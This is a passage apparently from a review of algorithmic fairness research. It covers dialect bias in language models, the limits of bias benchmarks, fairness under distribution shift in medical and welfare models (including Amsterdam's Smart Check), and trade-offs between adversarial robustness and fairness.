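*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon et al., 2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version of the same meaning. Three models rated the tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The African American English versions received more negative ratings, and the difference grew when the models saw both versions together. Training a model to give both versions the same score reduced the bias for some traits, but the improvement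 did not reliably carry over to side-by-side comparisons. A recruiter who uses a model to rank cover letters is making this kind of comparison. However, rating a tweet is different from making a hiring decision, and the models in this study are much less capable than those of late 2026.

Advice is harder to audit because there is no list of candidates to compare. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an earlier audit in which a model gave advice about people with different names. Across 42 prompt templates, the advice was least favourable for names associated with Black women.

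### Why bias benchmarks look better than real use

The best-known bias benchmark for language models, BBQ, consists of multiple-choice questions. A typical item mentions two people, such as a grandfather and his grandson, and asks which one struggles with technology. If the text doesn't contain the answer, the model should reply that it can't tell. By 2025, Anthropic's models did so almost every time.

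A near-perfect benchmark score shows that a model recognises when a question invites a stereotype and avoids giving one. An employer, however, asks for a number or a choice, so the model can't answer "can't tell". Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which bias was negligible in answers to benchmark questions but pronounced in advice on salary negotiations. They also cite Karvonen and Marks, who found that simple instructions not to discriminate stopped working when realistic details were added to hiring prompts. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

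The smaller differences Vohra and Ravikiran found may reflect better models or their deliberately short prompts. Finding out which would require running both sets of prompts on the same models.

### Developers' own tests

Developers can study real conversations, which outside researchers rarely see. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI replayed requests from ChatGPT users under different names. A second model checked whether differences between the replies reflected harmful stereotypes. It found such differences in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in about 1% for some tasks with an older model. The second model's ratings matched people's more often for gender than for race, so the figures for race are less certain.

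OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, phrased from different political angles, and reported that its GPT-5 models showed 30% less bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to users showed signs of political bias. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as requests for essays for and against a policy, and compared the quality of the replies. It rated Claude Opus 4.1 even-handed in 95% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

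These tests are useful mainly because others can repeat them. Each company chose its own definition of bias and used its own model as the judge, so the gap between 95% and 97% may be due more to the judge than to the models. Equal treatment of both sides is also a questionable target where the evidence favours one of them, because a model that defends a false claim about vaccines as skilfully as a true one would score well.

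### What a correction does over the years

Fairness criteria compare groups at one moment, but decisions also change people's later prospects. Lydia Liu and colleagues modelled this for loans in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). In one of their examples, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For a borrower who repays with probability p, the expected change is

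75 × p − 150 × (1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above two thirds. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan will lend only above 80%. If a fairness constraint lowers the cut-off for a disadvantaged group to 70%, the additional borrowers gain on average. If it lowers the cut-off to 55%, those with a 60% chance of repaying lose 15 points on average, and the group may end up with lower scores than before. Liu and colleagues proved that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can help or harm a group in this way.

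Their model covers only one round of loans, and people and institutions adapt over longer periods. The economist Conrad Miller (2017) studied US employers that had to follow affirmative-action rules while they held government contracts. The Black share of their staff rose by 0.8 percentage points in the first five years, and kept rising at a similar pace after the rules stopped applying. Miller thinks the employers had learned to assess applicants better. A software setting that adjusts cut-offs in the background might not teach anyone to do this, so its effects could disappear once it is switched off.

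### Open research questions

Researchers know much more about how to meet a fairness criterion than about who should choose it. In El Salvador, the ministry was concerned about gender, age and rural schools. The analysis focused on pupils who were old for their year, because the gap was largest there. This choice was reasonable, but girls or rural pupils might have chosen differently. In experiments, researchers could show affected people the lists that different criteria produce, including who gains and who loses a place, and test whether they agree more about the lists than about definitions of fairness.

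Researchers could test whether benchmark scores predict harm without waiting for discrimination cases. They could rank many models by benchmark score and compare the ranking with how biased the models' decisions are on real job applications. The models would assess the applications in parallel with human recruiters, and their decisions wouldn't affect anyone. The obstacle is getting access from employers, who have little to gain from discovering a bias that a court might later ask about.

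Fairness is hardest to measure in a system with no fixed purpose. As with robustness, testers need about 3,000 random cases to detect a failure that occurs once in a thousand. If a chatbot produces harmful stereotypes at that rate, but only in reference letters, and these make up 1% of its use, testers would need a random sample of about 300,000 conversations. They therefore have to decide in advance which tasks to examine closely, and they are likely to pick those where they already expect bias. Developers could publish how often people use their models for each kind of consequential decision, which would at least let others check whether the tests cover those decisions.

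## Does a fair system stay fair when conditions change?

Developers measure fairness on one dataset, but the people a system affects need it to be fair in other places and at later times. Fairness therefore needs its own kind of robustness, in which a fairness criterion, rather than accuracy, should stay stable. Binkyte and colleagues describe fairness as a requirement for stability when a protected attribute changes, and robustness as the same requirement when the environment changes. A system that has to stay fair in a new place must meet both requirements at once.

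### How a changed base rate affects each criterion

Suppose a classifier screens two groups of 1,000 people each for some outcome. In each group, 500 people have the outcome, and the classifier flags 350 of them and 150 of the other 500. Selection rates, error rates and positive predictive values are the same in both groups, so demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity all hold. If the base rate in the second group then falls from 50% to 20%, which criteria still hold depends on why it fell.

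In one version, the classifier detects a disease from its symptoms, and the disease becomes rarer while its symptoms stay the same. The classifier still flags 70% of ill people (now 140 of 200) and 30% of healthy people (now 240 of 800). Equalised odds still holds, but the other two criteria fail. Overall accuracy is still 70%, so a hospital that monitors only accuracy will not detect these failures.

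In another version, a lender predicts defaults from income and savings. The economy improves, and everyone in the second group becomes 60% less likely to default, but their applications look the same as before. The lender therefore flags the same 500 people, but now only 140 of them would default, along with 60 of the people it does not flag. This time, the lender's decisions still satisfy demographic parity but no longer satisfy equalised odds.

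| | Both groups at first | Second group, rarer disease | Second group, fewer defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 37% | 28% |

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove the general result behind the disease version. If p is a group's base rate, and TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates, then

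share flagged = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

If TPR and FPR stay fixed, the share of people flagged changes by (TPR − FPR) times the change in the base rate p, here 0.4 × 30 = 12 percentage points. Demographic parity can hold both before and after the change only if the classifier is no better than chance or the changes in the two groups cancel out. Equalised odds always holds under this assumption, which makes it attractive where people expect base rates to change.

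The proof assumes that, among people with the same outcome and group, the classifier's inputs have the same distribution as before. This is plausible when a disease becomes rarer, but less so when doctors start to screen more widely and find milder cases. Asiaee and Aryan also name credit risk as an application, but the assumption is doubtful there too, because people with good records start to default in a recession and the typical defaulter changes.

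Whichever version applies, the base rates now differ. The identity that Chouldechova pointed out implies that no adjustment can then restore all the criteria unless prediction is near-perfect, so the developer has to choose which one to restore.

### Models moved between hospitals

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model on 12,024 cases from a US teledermatology service to recognise 26 common skin conditions from photographs and basic patient data. They then tested it on other US cases and on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the US and 12.86 in Colombia, so someone who saw only the US results could reasonably have called the model fair.

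A second model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. The team trained it on patients from general units and tested it on patients from cardiac units at the same Boston medical centre. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both types of unit, but the model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units and more accurate for them in the cardiac units.

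The team then corrected the predictions to satisfy equalised odds by age. In the general units this worked almost perfectly, and the accuracy gap shrank to 0.8 points. In the cardiac units the same correction raised the violation of equalised odds from 0.05 to 0.16, and the accuracy gap grew to 11.4 points. The reversal for middle-aged patients probably explains part of this, since a correction in their favour would have helped the group that was already ahead.

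Two models are too few to show how often this happens. For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the disease, the protected attribute and the training method. They tested the models on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They mainly measured how much the rate of missed illness differed between groups. Without correction, this gap reached 30 percentage points between age groups. Several training methods closed it in Boston with little loss of accuracy, although for one task the fairer models' calibration differed more between groups.

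Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate at the other hospitals. Fairness carried over much less reliably. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in 3 more the relationship was positive but weak. A hospital that chose the fairest model on Boston data would therefore sometimes have been better off with another. In the other 8 combinations, fairness in Boston was a reasonable guide to fairness elsewhere, and for age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs it was an almost perfect one.

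The 2023 preprint *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* shows that the gap between two groups' error rates at a new site equals the gap at the original site plus the difference between the changes in each group's error rate. One model, trained in California, classified X-rays by whether they were free of disease, so a false positive meant labelling an ill patient healthy. In California, its false positive rate was practically the same for men and women. In Boston, the rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, which opened a gap of 3.2 points.

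### Moves between states and years

Differences in equipment partly explain why medical images vary between hospitals, but fairness can also fail to transfer when data come from a standard questionnaire. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding and colleagues (2021) used US census surveys to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained a model in one state, adjusted its cut-offs to satisfy demographic parity by race, and tested it in the other 49. Accuracy and the gap in selection rates varied widely between states, and the adjusted model often violated demographic parity outside the state where it was trained.

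Changes over time did much less damage. Models trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate by 2018, but the gap between racial groups hardly changed, with or without a correction. In the public programmes that Rodolfa and colleagues studied, cut-offs chosen on one period's data also still worked in the next. Neither result is strong evidence about longer periods or sudden changes. The US had no recession or pandemic between 2014 and 2018, and a stable national figure can also hide opposite changes in different states.

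### When a transfer can be guaranteed

Schrouff and colleagues explain failed transfers with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. They add the environment, such as the country or hospital unit, as a possible cause. An arrow from the environment to a variable means that the variable differs between environments, even among people who are alike in all its other causes. In the skin study, the environment could affect who the patients were, which conditions they had, and what their photographs looked like.

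The missing arrows make guarantees possible. Demographic parity is certain to transfer if, within each group, the model's inputs have the same distribution in both places. Equalised odds is certain to transfer if this is true among people who share both a group and an outcome. The lending version of the worked example meets the first condition, and the disease version meets the second.

If only the mix of groups changes, both conditions hold. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, build a definition of fairness on this case. Suppose a model selects 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, and let π be the share of the population that belongs to group 1. The overall selection rate is then

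0.8 − 0.4 × π

which ranges from 80% to 40% as the population changes. The width of that range is exactly the gap between the groups, so demographic parity means that the overall rate does not depend on who lives in the area. Taturyan and colleagues derive a training method with guarantees for any mix of groups, including mixes that the developer does not know in advance.

They consider the mix of groups the main source of bias when a model moves to a new population, but Schrouff and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. In the skin study they found evidence for all three arrows: the Colombian patients were older, some conditions were more or less common even at the same age and sex, and the images differed even for the same condition. The intensive-care units differed in their patients' age and sex, earlier illnesses and treatments. A guarantee that covers only the mix of groups would not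 have applied in either case.

Developers can also remove every input that breaks the conditions, but doing so in the intensive-care example would have left no inputs. A test may find no arrow even when one exists, because small samples can easily miss a real difference.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam began developing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation, in 2019. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so wrongly flagging an applicant can cause harm. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project's history, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives a technical analysis of the model and its results.

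The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city judged fairness by the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. This share depends on base rates. In the disease version of the worked example, it rises from 15% to 24% in the second group, although the error rates stay the same.

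In the first tests, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city then reweighted the training data by nationality, much as Kamiran and Calders propose. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, though Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

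In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others. It also flagged more people than the city had intended, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed an investigation. The project manager wanted another year to improve it. But in November Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said that such a biased model would have been very hard to justify. The city went back to its caseworkers, although it had also measured bias in their decisions and had not corrected it.

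A change in the base rate probably explains the excess flags. More than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. If 7% was also the true share of people worth investigating, and the scores were accurate for training data split evenly between the two labels, the cut-off score of 0.56 would have meant only about a 9% probability that a person was worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports points out that a higher cut-off would easily have solved this problem.

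Nobody has fully explained why the bias changed direction. The applicants may have changed, the correction may have fitted the earlier data too closely, or the change may have been due to chance. If, for example, the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the relative difference would be 22%. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points, so there might have been no real difference. The city was still right to stop treating the model as fair, because it could no longer show that it was.

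The official description of the model doesn't reflect the later evidence. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the pre-pilot claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### The same fairness score, different people

Chance affects fairness even when conditions stay the same. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) reports that common fairness measures vary widely with the sample a developer draws. In one experiment on HELOC, a set of US home-credit applications, the researchers trained 10,000 models, each on its own sample of 1,000 records, and compared each model's fairness on its sample with its fairness on the full dataset. A company that tests only one model on one sample may therefore report a small fairness gap by luck.

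A stable group statistic can also hide unstable decisions. Suppose a lender retrains its model on a new sample of past borrowers. The old and new models each refuse 250 of the same 1,000 applicants, with the same selection and error rates in every group, but only 200 people are refused by both. The two models score the same on every group criterion, yet 100 people get a different answer only because of which sample the lender used.

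In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2024), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues measure how stable each person's prediction is by the probability that two models, trained the same way on different samples, agree about that person. They found that for many people the decision was close to arbitrary, and that much of the apparent unfairness in standard research datasets came from this variation between models. This matters for group fairness too, because predictions tend to be less stable for groups with little data. A lender might approve equal shares of two groups while its decisions in one of them depend much more on which sample the model was trained on.

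Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that arbitrary decisions are usually not wrong in themselves, but become a serious problem when many organisations rely on the same model or data, because the same people are then rejected everywhere. The first claim seems right for one lender among many, since a rejected applicant can go elsewhere, but it is less convincing for a welfare office, where applicants have no alternative.

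Averaging many models makes most decisions more stable. But if 52 of 100 models reject someone, most of another 100 might easily approve them, which suggests that the data don't settle the case. Cooper and colleagues let their system abstain in such cases, but the decision then passes to a person, who may be no more consistent.

### Monitoring

Fairness at one site is a poor predictor of fairness at another, so Yang and colleagues recommend that hospitals continuously monitor results for each group instead of relying on a developer's assurance. The main difficulty is the amount of data this takes. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a model misses 35% of cases in one group and 30% in another, a hospital needs about 1,370 confirmed cases in each. If 5% of patients have the disease, that means about 27,000 patients per group. A small hospital could use the model for years before it had enough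 evidence, especially about minorities.

Staff can measure selection rates immediately, without waiting for diagnoses. In the disease version of the worked example, they would soon see the share of the second group flagged by the model drop from 50% to 38%. They would know that something had changed, but not whether the model had become unfair. Amsterdam's criterion does require investigators to check people, but only those the model flagged.

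With language models, conditions can change when the supplier releases a new version. In Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, the direction of bias differed between older and newer models. An employer that tested one version therefore has to test the next one too, even if its applicants stay the same.

Few independent studies have examined how deployed systems behave over time. One is *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audits a public employment agency using five years of real decisions. Its introduction notes that there is little empirical evidence on public-sector systems in actual use.

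### Local adjustment

A site that finds a gap can adjust the model to its own population. Ding and colleagues compared a single national correction for demographic parity with separate models and corrections in each state. Both approaches nearly removed the national gap of about 17 points between Black and white people. The state models were a point more accurate, at 80.2% against 79.2%, but they had a similar advantage when neither they nor the national model was corrected, so the gain came from training locally. Correcting for fairness lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points with either approach.

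Asiaee and Aryan propose an adjustment that does not have to wait for new outcomes. It estimates each group's new base rate, corrects the scores accordingly, and sets new cut-offs that select equal shares of each group. The simplest way to estimate the base rate uses the known error rates. If a classifier with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% flags 38% of a group, then

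p = (0.38 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.2

This method recovers the base rate in the disease version of the example. But suppose the base rate is still 50%, and a new scanner has lowered the true positive rate to 50% and the false positive rate to 26%. The classifier then flags 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 26% = 38% again, and the method wrongly estimates a base rate below 50%. A hospital should confirm some diagnoses by hand before it trusts the estimate. Discrimination law may also rule out the separate cut-offs.

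### Training for many environments

Developers can also try to build a model that needs less adjustment. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that training on data from several centres helped models perform well at new ones. Otherwise, specificity (the share of healthy patients whom a model correctly clears) fell by up to 24% at new centres. These findings concern accuracy, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a model that stays accurate at a new centre may not stay fair there.

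They suggest choosing models whose internal features contain little information about patients' age, sex or race. They tested this in 42 combinations of hospital data, disease and attribute. On average, such models had smaller gaps at new sites than the models with the smallest gaps in Boston. A likely reason is that a model that uses race as a shortcut relies on a link between race and disease that may exist only in one place. The approach needs no data from the new site. But an average over 42 settings doesn't guarantee smaller gaps at any one hospital, and for some diseases, such as breast cancer, a model should take sex into account.

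Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting some data from the intended site early, then running the model there silently, without letting it influence decisions. Amsterdam did something similar before its pilot. Investigators re-examined flagged applications without consequences for the applicants, but the corrected model still failed a year later. A silent trial can reveal a gap that exists at the time, but developers need fresh cases to test whether their correction works.

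## Does making a system robust make it less fair?

Adversarial training raises a model's average accuracy under attack, but some classes gain much more from it than others. Robust fairness means that a model resists altered inputs equally well across classes or groups of people. Most of the evidence that robustness and fairness conflict comes from image classes, where both are easiest to measure.

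### Cats and cars

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, which has equally many images in each of its ten classes. After adversarial training, the network correctly classified 93% of ordinary automobile images and 67% of attacked ones. For cats, the figures were 65% and 17%. Their error rates for the two hardest and two easiest classes were:

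| | Cat | Dog | Ship | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, ordinary training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Ordinary images, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| Attacked images, ordinary training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attacked images, adversarial training | 82.7% | 66.4% | 40.8% | 34.3% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy under attack for every class, though the gain for cars was almost four times the gain for cats. The harm was on ordinary images, where the accuracy gap between cats and cars grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points.

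Whether this counts as a loss of fairness depends on how one compares the classes. The error rates for cats and cars both roughly tripled, so the robust model may be worse on every class in about the same proportion. To test whether the larger gap merely reflects lower average accuracy, Xu and colleagues analysed a simple theoretical case in which robust training hardly changes the average.

### Why the harder class loses

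In this case, the data in each class are normally distributed, but one class is more spread out than the other. An example with a single measurement is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the measurement has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the easy class, a mean of +2 and a standard deviation of 2 in the hard class, and the classes are equally common. The model makes the fewest mistakes with a cut-off at −0.34, where the density curves of the two classes cross.

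Suppose an attacker can move any measurement by up to 1. The attacker will push each case towards the other class, so the classes behave as if their centres were at −1 and +1. The curves then cross at 0.24. Because the easy class is more tightly packed, its cases now outnumber those of the hard class around zero. Moving the cut-off towards the hard class therefore prevents more mistakes on easy cases than it adds on hard ones.

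| | Easy class, no attack | Hard class, no attack | Easy class, attacked | Hard class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors with the ordinary cut-off | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| Errors with the robust cut-off | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 35.2% |

Robust training reduces the average error under attack only slightly, from 25.3% to 23.0%, and in doing so opens a 24-point gap between two classes that were almost equally robust before. Xu and colleagues proved that the shift always goes in this direction for clouds of this kind, as long as the attacker can't push the two centres past each other.

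Their theorem shows that robust training can favour the easy class even when overall accuracy hardly falls. But it doesn't fully match the experiment, because in the theory the easy class becomes more accurate on ordinary data, whereas the network's error rate for cars went up.

In *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) call this case a toy example and analyse another in which both classes are equally spread out but one is more common. Robust training then lowers accuracy on both classes, because the model has to stop using informative features that an attacker can easily alter. It also shifts errors towards the rare class because, with weaker evidence, the model relies more on how common each class is.

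The second effect can be very large. In one of their examples, the data have four strong features and 48 faint ones, and one class is 7.4 times as common as the other. The best ordinary model misclassifies fewer than one case in a thousand in either class. The best robust model still makes almost no mistakes on the common class but misclassifies half of the rare one. This is a serious concern for robust detectors of rare diseases. Class imbalance can't explain the result for cats, though, since CIFAR-10 has as many cats as cars. The effect of imbalance also changes when extreme values are more frequent than in a bell curve.

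### Do more robust models have larger gaps?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that accuracy also differs between classes in ordinary models, and that adversarial training widens the gaps. Different network designs had low accuracy on much the same classes, and changing the training settings had little effect. The researchers therefore suspect that the data is the cause, since some classes, such as cats and dogs, look alike and models confuse them.

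*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compared 22 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard. It scored each class by the average size of change to an image that the model is guaranteed to withstand. Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models. The other five models classify ImageNet photographs, and two of them had a class with a score of zero despite respectable average scores.

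Shah and colleagues also found that models with higher average scores had larger gaps between their best and worst classes, which they interpret as a tension between robustness and fairness. For the 17 CIFAR-10 models, their figures give a rank correlation of 0.90 between the average score and the gap. But they also report a Gini coefficient, which divides the differences between classes by the average score. Its rank correlation with the average score is −0.81, so by this measure more robust models tend to be more equal across classes. For the five ImageNet models, too, the average score correlates positively with the gap and negatively with the Gini coefficient.

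Two of the models illustrate why. The model with the smallest gap scores 0.158 on its best class and 0.047 on its worst. The model with the highest average has a best-class score of 0.654 and a worst-class score of 0.335. Its gap is almost three times as large, but its worst-class score is higher than the first model's best. It would be strange to call the first model fairer in any sense that matters. All 22 models had some form of robust training, so the comparison also can't show how such training affects an ordinary model.

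### Image classes are not social groups

A natural objection is that nobody is wronged when a model recognises cars better than cats. Differences between classes can still be dangerous, for example if a car's camera is easier to fool about pedestrians than about lorries, but this is a safety problem rather than discrimination.

The theory doesn't apply directly to groups such as men and women either. A lender's model predicts who will repay and who will default, and both classes include men and women. If robust training moves the cut-off so that the model misses more defaults, this affects each group mainly in proportion to how many of its members default.

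Research on faces shows that demographic groups can also differ in robustness. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) measured how much a photograph has to change before a model gives a different answer. They point out that a model can be perfectly accurate for two groups even though an attacker could change its answer for 70% of the people in one group and only 30% in the other. An audit of ordinary accuracy would miss this difference. They then tested five common network designs on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, by having them estimate a person's age group. In all five, photographs of Black people tended to be easier to attack than others, and photographs of Asian people harder. The researchers consider guessing age from a face a flawed task and use it only to demonstrate the problem.

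*Two-Face* (2021) audits commercial face-recognition systems. In one task, accuracy on the original photographs differed by at most three percentage points between Black and white men and women. Adding noise barely changed overall accuracy but widened the gap to 17.5 points in one system, Face++. But a gap in the same system's age estimates shrank by almost 11 points.

These studies only partly answer the objection. They show that attacks can affect groups unequally, but Nanda and colleagues trained their networks in the ordinary way, so their results aren't evidence that robust training causes the inequality.

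Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, tested this on Adult, an older set of US census records. Their models predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, while an attacker could slightly alter numbers such as age and working hours. An ordinary small neural network predicted a high income for men 18.6 percentage points more often than for women, and the gap grew to 24.2 points under attack. With adversarial training, the gap was 18.3 points without an attack and 18.9 with one. Adversarial training therefore barely changed the existing gap and prevented most of the increase an attack would have caused.

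The results for equal opportunity are less reassuring. In a simpler model, the equal opportunity gap between men and women who really had high incomes grew from 12 to 17 points after adversarial training. This increase may be due to chance, because the study has only three training runs and the gap varied by more than four points between them. But Rivas and Frank also cite an earlier study by Sooksatra and colleagues, which found that adversarial training can worsen a measure of equalised odds on the same data. Rivas and Frank also trained with weaker attacks than they used in testing, and training with stronger ones might have had larger side effects.

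### What repairs cost

To reduce the gaps between image classes, Xu and colleagues started from an adversarially trained network and repeatedly checked which classes had unusually high error rates. They separated each class's errors under attack into images the model gets wrong anyway and images it gets wrong only when someone alters them.

Giving a weak class more weight in training reduced its ordinary errors but did little for its robustness. Giving more weight to the robustness of the class "deer" reduced its errors caused by attacks but increased its ordinary errors. Training weak classes on larger alterations worked better. Combining reweighting with larger alterations lowered the worst class's error rate under attack from 82.7% to 69.5%, but raised the average error rate on ordinary images from 15.5% to 17.0%.

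That seems a modest sacrifice, and it isn't always necessary. On a collection of house-number photographs, the same combination reduced the worst class's error under attack from 73.7% to 64.0% and the average ordinary error from 9.4% to 7.7%. At least part of the conflict there must have come from inefficient training rather than an unavoidable trade-off. Still, a model that misclassifies 69.5% of attacked images in its worst class isn't safe for that class.

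*Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) describes other repairs, which penalise differences between classes, adjust the training settings for each class, or train for the least favourable mix of classes. It also cites a finding that training against larger alterations makes robustness more uneven across classes, so developers who aim for more robustness will probably need more repair.

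Making a model fairer can also make it less robust. Cresswell's *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes work by Tran and colleagues in which fairness corrections moved the decision boundary closer to the training examples on average, so smaller changes to an input could alter the prediction. The groups a correction is meant to help may become the easiest to attack. Cresswell looked specifically for negative interactions, so his review shows that conflicts exist between all the components he considers, but not how common they are.

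### One formula for two properties

Robustness and fairness also have a close mathematical connection. Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar outputs, and robustness requires the same of similar images. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, express both as

if d_X(x, x′) ≤ ε, then d_Z(D(x), D(x′)) ≤ δ

Here x and x′ are two inputs, D(x) is the system's decision about x, d_X and d_Z measure distances between inputs and between decisions, and ε and δ are the limits. d_X compares pixel values for adversarial robustness and applicants for individual fairness.

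Robustness and individual fairness have the same form, so methods developed for one can serve the other. In 2020, Mikhail Yurochkin and colleagues used the search from adversarial training to alter features of a person that should make no difference, and trained the model to treat the altered person like the original. The same year, Samuel Yeom and Matt Fredrikson used randomised smoothing, which adds noise and averages the results, to make models individually fair by a given measure of similarity.

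Gupta and colleagues use the formula to monitor systems after release. Their monitor stores every input and decision. When a new case arrives, it searches the record for similar cases with a different result. If it finds any, it raises an alarm and shows them to a person. The monitor doesn't need access to the inside of the model, and it took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per decision for image classifiers with over 350 million parameters. It still works if the population has changed since training, because it checks only the decisions the system has made.

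In tests, the best CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard set off about a fifth as many alarms as the worst one. For two ordinary models that predicted reoffending from COMPAS data, the alarm rates were 1.8% and 55.4%, so human reviewers' workload could depend heavily on which model is used.

The method has several limits in settings such as lending. An alarm doesn't show which of two decisions was wrong, and any firm cut-off will cause some alarms. A lender that unfairly rejects everyone in a district may never set off an alarm, because it treats them all alike. The monitor also has to keep every applicant's file, which puts individual fairness in some tension with privacy. A monitor for group fairness needs only a few running totals.

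### Where the likeness ends

The formula doesn't specify which inputs count as similar. For images, researchers can ask people whether two pictures look the same, and people usually agree once they know what the system is for. For job applicants, people often disagree about who is similar. An applicant may have a two-year career gap because she looked after a child. An employer who counts the gap as a difference and one who ignores it disagree about what she is owed, and more data about her won't settle that. A monitor can apply either view consistently, but the absence of an alert only means that the system has followed the view someone chose.

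A model should give the same answer when someone alters a photograph of a stop sign, because the sign is still a stop sign. But a loan applicant who pays off part of a debt has made a real change, and she may reasonably want it to count. A lender that makes its model robust to small changes in debt would protect itself against false statements, but it would also reduce the effect of honest improvements, so a defence against attackers may be unfair to applicants.

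### Training for the worst-off group

Worst-group training, a form of distributionally robust optimisation, also comes from research on both robustness and fairness. In 2018 Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a version for fairness. They were concerned about services that work badly for a minority, for example because of how its members speak. Dissatisfied users leave, so the next model has even less data about the group and works even worse for it. Their method protects every group above a chosen size, even if the developer doesn't know who belongs to it.

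A developer can limit the average loss of every large group by minimising the average loss of the worst-served 10% of users. No group that makes up at least 10% of users can have a higher average loss than this, because the worst-served 10% are the users with the highest losses. The weakness is that mislabelled examples also have high losses, so training may fit the model to mistakes in the data.

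Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues instead used groups known in advance, and they did so to improve robustness. On bird photographs, worst-group training raised accuracy on the worst group from 60% to about 85% when they also kept the network from fitting its training examples too closely. The same procedure would count as a fairness method if the groups were men and women instead of birds on land and water.

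However, worst-group training does not aim for equal error rates. Suppose one model has error rates of 10% and 20% for two groups, and another has 21% for both. Worst-group training would favor the first model, while requiring equal error rates would favor the second. The first model seems better here, since its error rate is lower for both groups. But if errors affect who gets something scarce, such as jobs, people may have good reason to care about the gap itself.

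### Conflicts as incompatible demands

Binkyte and colleagues offer a general explanation of such conflicts. They view fairness and robustness as stability under different kinds of change, and they extend this view to the other components of trustworthy AI. Privacy requires a model to stay stable when developers add or remove one person's data. Explainability requires a model to react to relevant changes and ignore irrelevant ones. But a model can gain accuracy from any pattern that helps prediction, including patterns that these requirements forbid. In their view, conflicts arise when developers suppress such patterns indiscriminately, and knowledge of causes can reduce these conflicts by showing which patterns to suppress.

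They illustrate this with 6,000 simulated hospital patients, for whom a model predicts readmission within 30 days. The simulation contains five relevant influences:

- Age affects laboratory results, which affect readmission. Binkyte and colleagues treat this as a legitimate medical reason.
- Age also affects the type of insurance, which affects readmission. They treat this as unfair.
- Age has a small direct effect on readmission, which they also rule out.
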